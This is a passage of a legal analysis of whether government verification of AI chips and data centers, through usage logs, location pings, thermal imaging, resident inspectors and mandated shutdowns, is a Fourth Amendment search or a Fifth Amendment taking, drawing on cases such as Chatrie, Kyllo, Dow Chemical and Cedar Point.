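In 2025, before *Chatrie*, Lu proposed a way to divide cloud data. In her view, the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect figures such as how much computing a customer bought, because the provider records them for its own business, much as the telephone company recorded dialed numbers. Encrypted content should remain protected. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers keep their own encryption keys, and they offer *confidential computing*, in which special hardware hides data from the provider even while a chip is processing it. Lu compares this to putting papers in a locked container.

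The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a right to privacy, because it resembles writing in a foreign language, and the police may translate a letter they lawfully obtained. The usual reply is that an encryption key, unlike a language anyone can learn, is meant to keep everyone else out.

*Chatrie* makes that dispute less important. Google could read Location History data, and searched it to answer the warrant, but Chatrie still had a reasonable expectation of privacy in it. A customer might therefore have a privacy claim in its training data even if the data is unencrypted, which is more protection than Lu's argument needed. Encryption would still help show that the customer had not really shared the data.

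The decision supports Lu's treatment of usage figures less well. The location records in *Carpenter* also belonged to the carriers, which kept them for business reasons, but the Court protected them because they were so revealing. Whether a usage log is protected therefore can't depend only on who keeps it and why. A drug company's monthly total of chip-hours reveals little more than its bill does, but a minute-by-minute record of every job might let a competitor work out when the company began training a new model and roughly how large it was. Lu's distinction holds up well for totals but becomes weaker as the figures become more detailed.

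The justices' other approaches lead to similar uncertainty. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie*, would ask whether the government searched someone's property. He noted that a Virginia statute defines computer data as property, which would help customers of the Virginia data center protect their files. He also relied on users' ability to edit and delete their Location History, but customers can rarely edit or delete a provider's billing logs. In dissent, Justice Alito distinguished Google's files from the historical facts that Google had extracted from them. If courts adopted that distinction, a report of chip-hours would not count as a search of the customer's files, even if the provider had to read its own records to write it.

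The method of collection also matters, and Lu distinguishes a law that makes providers report what they already know from one that makes them search for information. The Sixth Circuit held in 2020 that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files for images of child abuse, because federal law required Google to report such images but not to scan for them. Cloud companies do not appear to examine customers' training jobs now. If Congress ordered them to, they would probably be acting as government agents. Lu adds that forcing them to build a way around their own encryption would also violate the First Amendment. She prefers chips that measure and report their own use without revealing the customer's data.

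### Trackers on boats and in chips

Cases about fishing boats suggest how courts might treat such reporting. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing*, federal rules required more than 1,300 charter boats to carry a device that normally reported their position at least hourly, even on private trips. The Fifth Circuit set the requirement aside in 2023 because Congress had not authorized it and the agency had neither properly addressed the boat owners' privacy objections nor weighed the costs. The court did not have to decide whether the tracking violated the Fourth Amendment, but it doubted that the exception for closely regulated industries applied.

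Maine's lobster fishermen were less successful in challenging a state rule that requires those with federal permits to install a tracker that shares their location whenever the boat is in the water. Frank Thompson and other fishermen sued, but in November 2025 the First Circuit affirmed the dismissal of their case, holding that commercial lobstering is closely regulated and that the tracking met *Burger*'s conditions. According to *Court sides with government regulators over tracking commercial lobster boats* (Noyes, 2025), the judges called the searches "minimally intrusive" and emphasized that they left officials no discretion.

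Thompson asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling in March 2026. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that attaching a tracker to a private boat is a physical intrusion like the one in *Jones*, and that the state may not track a boat while its owner is using it for pleasure. Maine replies in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that Thompson did not raise the physical-intrusion argument in the First Circuit and had conceded that lobstering is closely regulated. The Cato Institute, which supports Thompson, warns that any agency could copy the scheme for the industry it regulates.

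An AI agency might well want to check where chips are. It could verify a chip's approximate location by timing the chip's reply to a coded message from a trusted server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the server were in Virginia, the round trip to a chip in Beijing, about 11,000 kilometers away, would take at least 73 milliseconds. A much quicker reply would show that the chip was closer.

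Reporting a chip's location intrudes on privacy much less than tracking a boat does. A chip in a server hall doesn't track people's movements, and its location usually reveals only that it hasn't moved. But the First Circuit's reasoning about boat trackers depends on lobstering being closely regulated, which AI is not. Without the exception for closely regulated industries, the government would need consent, a warrant or a reporting duty that companies could challenge before facing a penalty.

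Reports on what the chips are doing would be more intrusive. The American Farm Bureau Federation (2026) asks the Court to consider whether Maine may track a boat while it does unregulated work. A cloud company could raise the same objection to monitoring chips that design proteins or edit film. The government would answer that it cannot tell permitted from prohibited uses without monitoring both. That argument supports measuring the number of operations but not reading the protein designs.

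How the reporting feature gets into the chip could also matter. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), federal agents hid a radio beeper in a can of ether, with the seller's permission, before James Karo received it. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate his rights, because the can was not yet his. In *Jones*, by contrast, agents attached a tracker to a car the suspect already used. A feature that Nvidia builds in before selling a chip resembles the beeper in *Karo*, while a device that inspectors add to installed chips resembles the tracker in *Jones*. The *Karo* comparison is inexact, because the seller there cooperated willingly, whereas a statute would compel Nvidia.

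*Karo* also limits what the government may do with a built-in device. The Court held that monitoring the beeper inside a private house was a search because it revealed something about the interior that agents could not have seen from outside. A chip reporting from the researcher's garage would therefore raise a much more serious problem than one reporting from a commercial server hall.

### Thermal images of a data center

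Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, so officials can use a thermal camera on an aircraft to see whether its cooling equipment is under heavy load.

The government would rely on *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986). After Dow refused a second inspection of its 2,000-acre plant in Michigan, the Environmental Protection Agency hired a commercial photographer to fly over it with a precision mapping camera. Enlargements could show wires half an inch thick. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that this was not a search, because the open areas of a large industrial site are more like a field than the yard of a house. Chief Justice Burger added that Dow could expect privacy inside its buildings and that using satellites or similar equipment might require a warrant. He also wrote that a device that penetrated walls to record trade secrets would raise far more serious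 questions.

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents parked across the street from Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon and scanned it with a thermal imager. The garage roof and one wall were unusually hot, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana, and the agents used the scan to help get a warrant. The Court held, again five to four, that the scan itself was a search. Justice Scalia wrote that officials need a warrant before using technology not in general public use to learn details of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by entering.

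Scalia distinguished *Dow* because an industrial site does not have the special protection of a home. Taking a thermal image of the Virginia data center is therefore probably not a search. The image would show roughly how much power the building uses, which the electric company already knows, but not which chips are inside or whether they are training a model. The owner could argue that heat reveals activity in a closed building, where the Court recognized an expectation of privacy even in *Dow*. That argument would be stronger if a more sensitive instrument could identify particular training runs from outside.

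Under *Kyllo*, however, the government needs a warrant to look for the heat of a small cluster in the researcher's garage with a thermal imager, unless such devices are now in general public use. Companies sell thermal cameras that plug into a phone for a few hundred dollars, so the government could at least argue that they are. Using detailed electricity data instead might not avoid the warrant requirement. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit held that a city utility searched homes when it collected data on their electricity use at 15-minute intervals. The court found the searches reasonable, partly because the city was not using them to enforce criminal law.

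Before *Kyllo*, Koplow (1991) examined in *Back to the Future and Up to the Sky* whether the United States could constitutionally carry out the proposed Open Skies treaty, which would let countries fly over one another's territory with cameras and other sensors. He concluded that it could, but only with certain limits. The treaty, signed in 1992, permitted infrared sensors but restricted their resolution. The United States left it in 2020. China could in any case photograph the Virginia site from its own satellites without American help, and the Fourth Amendment would not apply.

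### When monitoring takes property

The government may have to pay compensation for monitoring equipment that stays in a building, even if the monitoring is a reasonable search. Under *Cedar Point*, many rights of entry are takings, which require compensation.

The union organizers in that case could enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that this access was a taking because it deprived the farmers of their right to exclude others, even though the organizers came only on some days. A resident inspector with a desk in the Virginia data center would be there far more often.

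The Court recognized three situations in which an entry is not a taking:

- An isolated trespass is an ordinary wrong for which the owner can sue.
- Some entries never violated the owner's rights, because the law has long allowed them. These include arrests and searches that satisfy the Fourth Amendment.
- The government can make access a condition of a permit or other benefit if the condition passes *Dolan*'s test of relatedness and rough proportionality.

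A chip count under a valid warrant fits the exception for lawful searches, so the owner would receive no compensation. A resident inspector fits that exception less easily, because the traditional right to search covered temporary entries, and an owner could argue that someone who stays for years is occupying the building. The permit exception is a better basis, and the Court mentioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspections as an example of a permit condition. If Congress licensed large clusters because they were dangerous, a resident inspector at a site with 214,000 chips would probably be proportionate, but an inspector for each room might not be.

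The company could answer that running computers in its own building is an ordinary use of property, not a government benefit. *Cedar Point* supports that answer, because the Court wrote that ordinary uses of property are not a special benefit that the government can withhold until the owner gives up a constitutional right. The government could reply that AI inspectors would come because of a risk to the public, while the Court noted that the organizers' access in *Cedar Point* had nothing to do with any such risk. The government's case would depend heavily on its evidence that large training runs are dangerous.

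A requirement to install cameras and sensors could also be challenged under *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), which concerned a New York law that made landlords accept cable television equipment on their buildings. The Court held that this was a taking because the equipment, though only a thin cable and a few small boxes, permanently occupied the landlord's property. A facility owner who won on this basis might receive no more than rent for some rack space. The owner could not use the precedent to keep the cameras out, because courts rarely block a taking if the owner can sue for payment.

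A shutdown could cost far more. Article VII would require chips to be turned off if the treaty body could not verify their use. If each H100 earned an assumed $2 an hour, the lab would lose about $5.1 million a day on its 107,000 chips. But courts treat restricting how a company uses its property differently from occupying it. For restrictions, they normally weigh the financial loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking. A lab that lost a week of training would probably get no compensation unless Congress chose to provide it.

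Congress could reduce the compensation owed for permanent equipment by requiring data center owners to buy and maintain the cameras, as landlords do with smoke detectors. The Court suggested in *Loretto* that the case might have been different if the landlord had owned the installation. But China would have less reason to trust a camera owned by the company under inspection, so inspectors would need a way to seal and test it.
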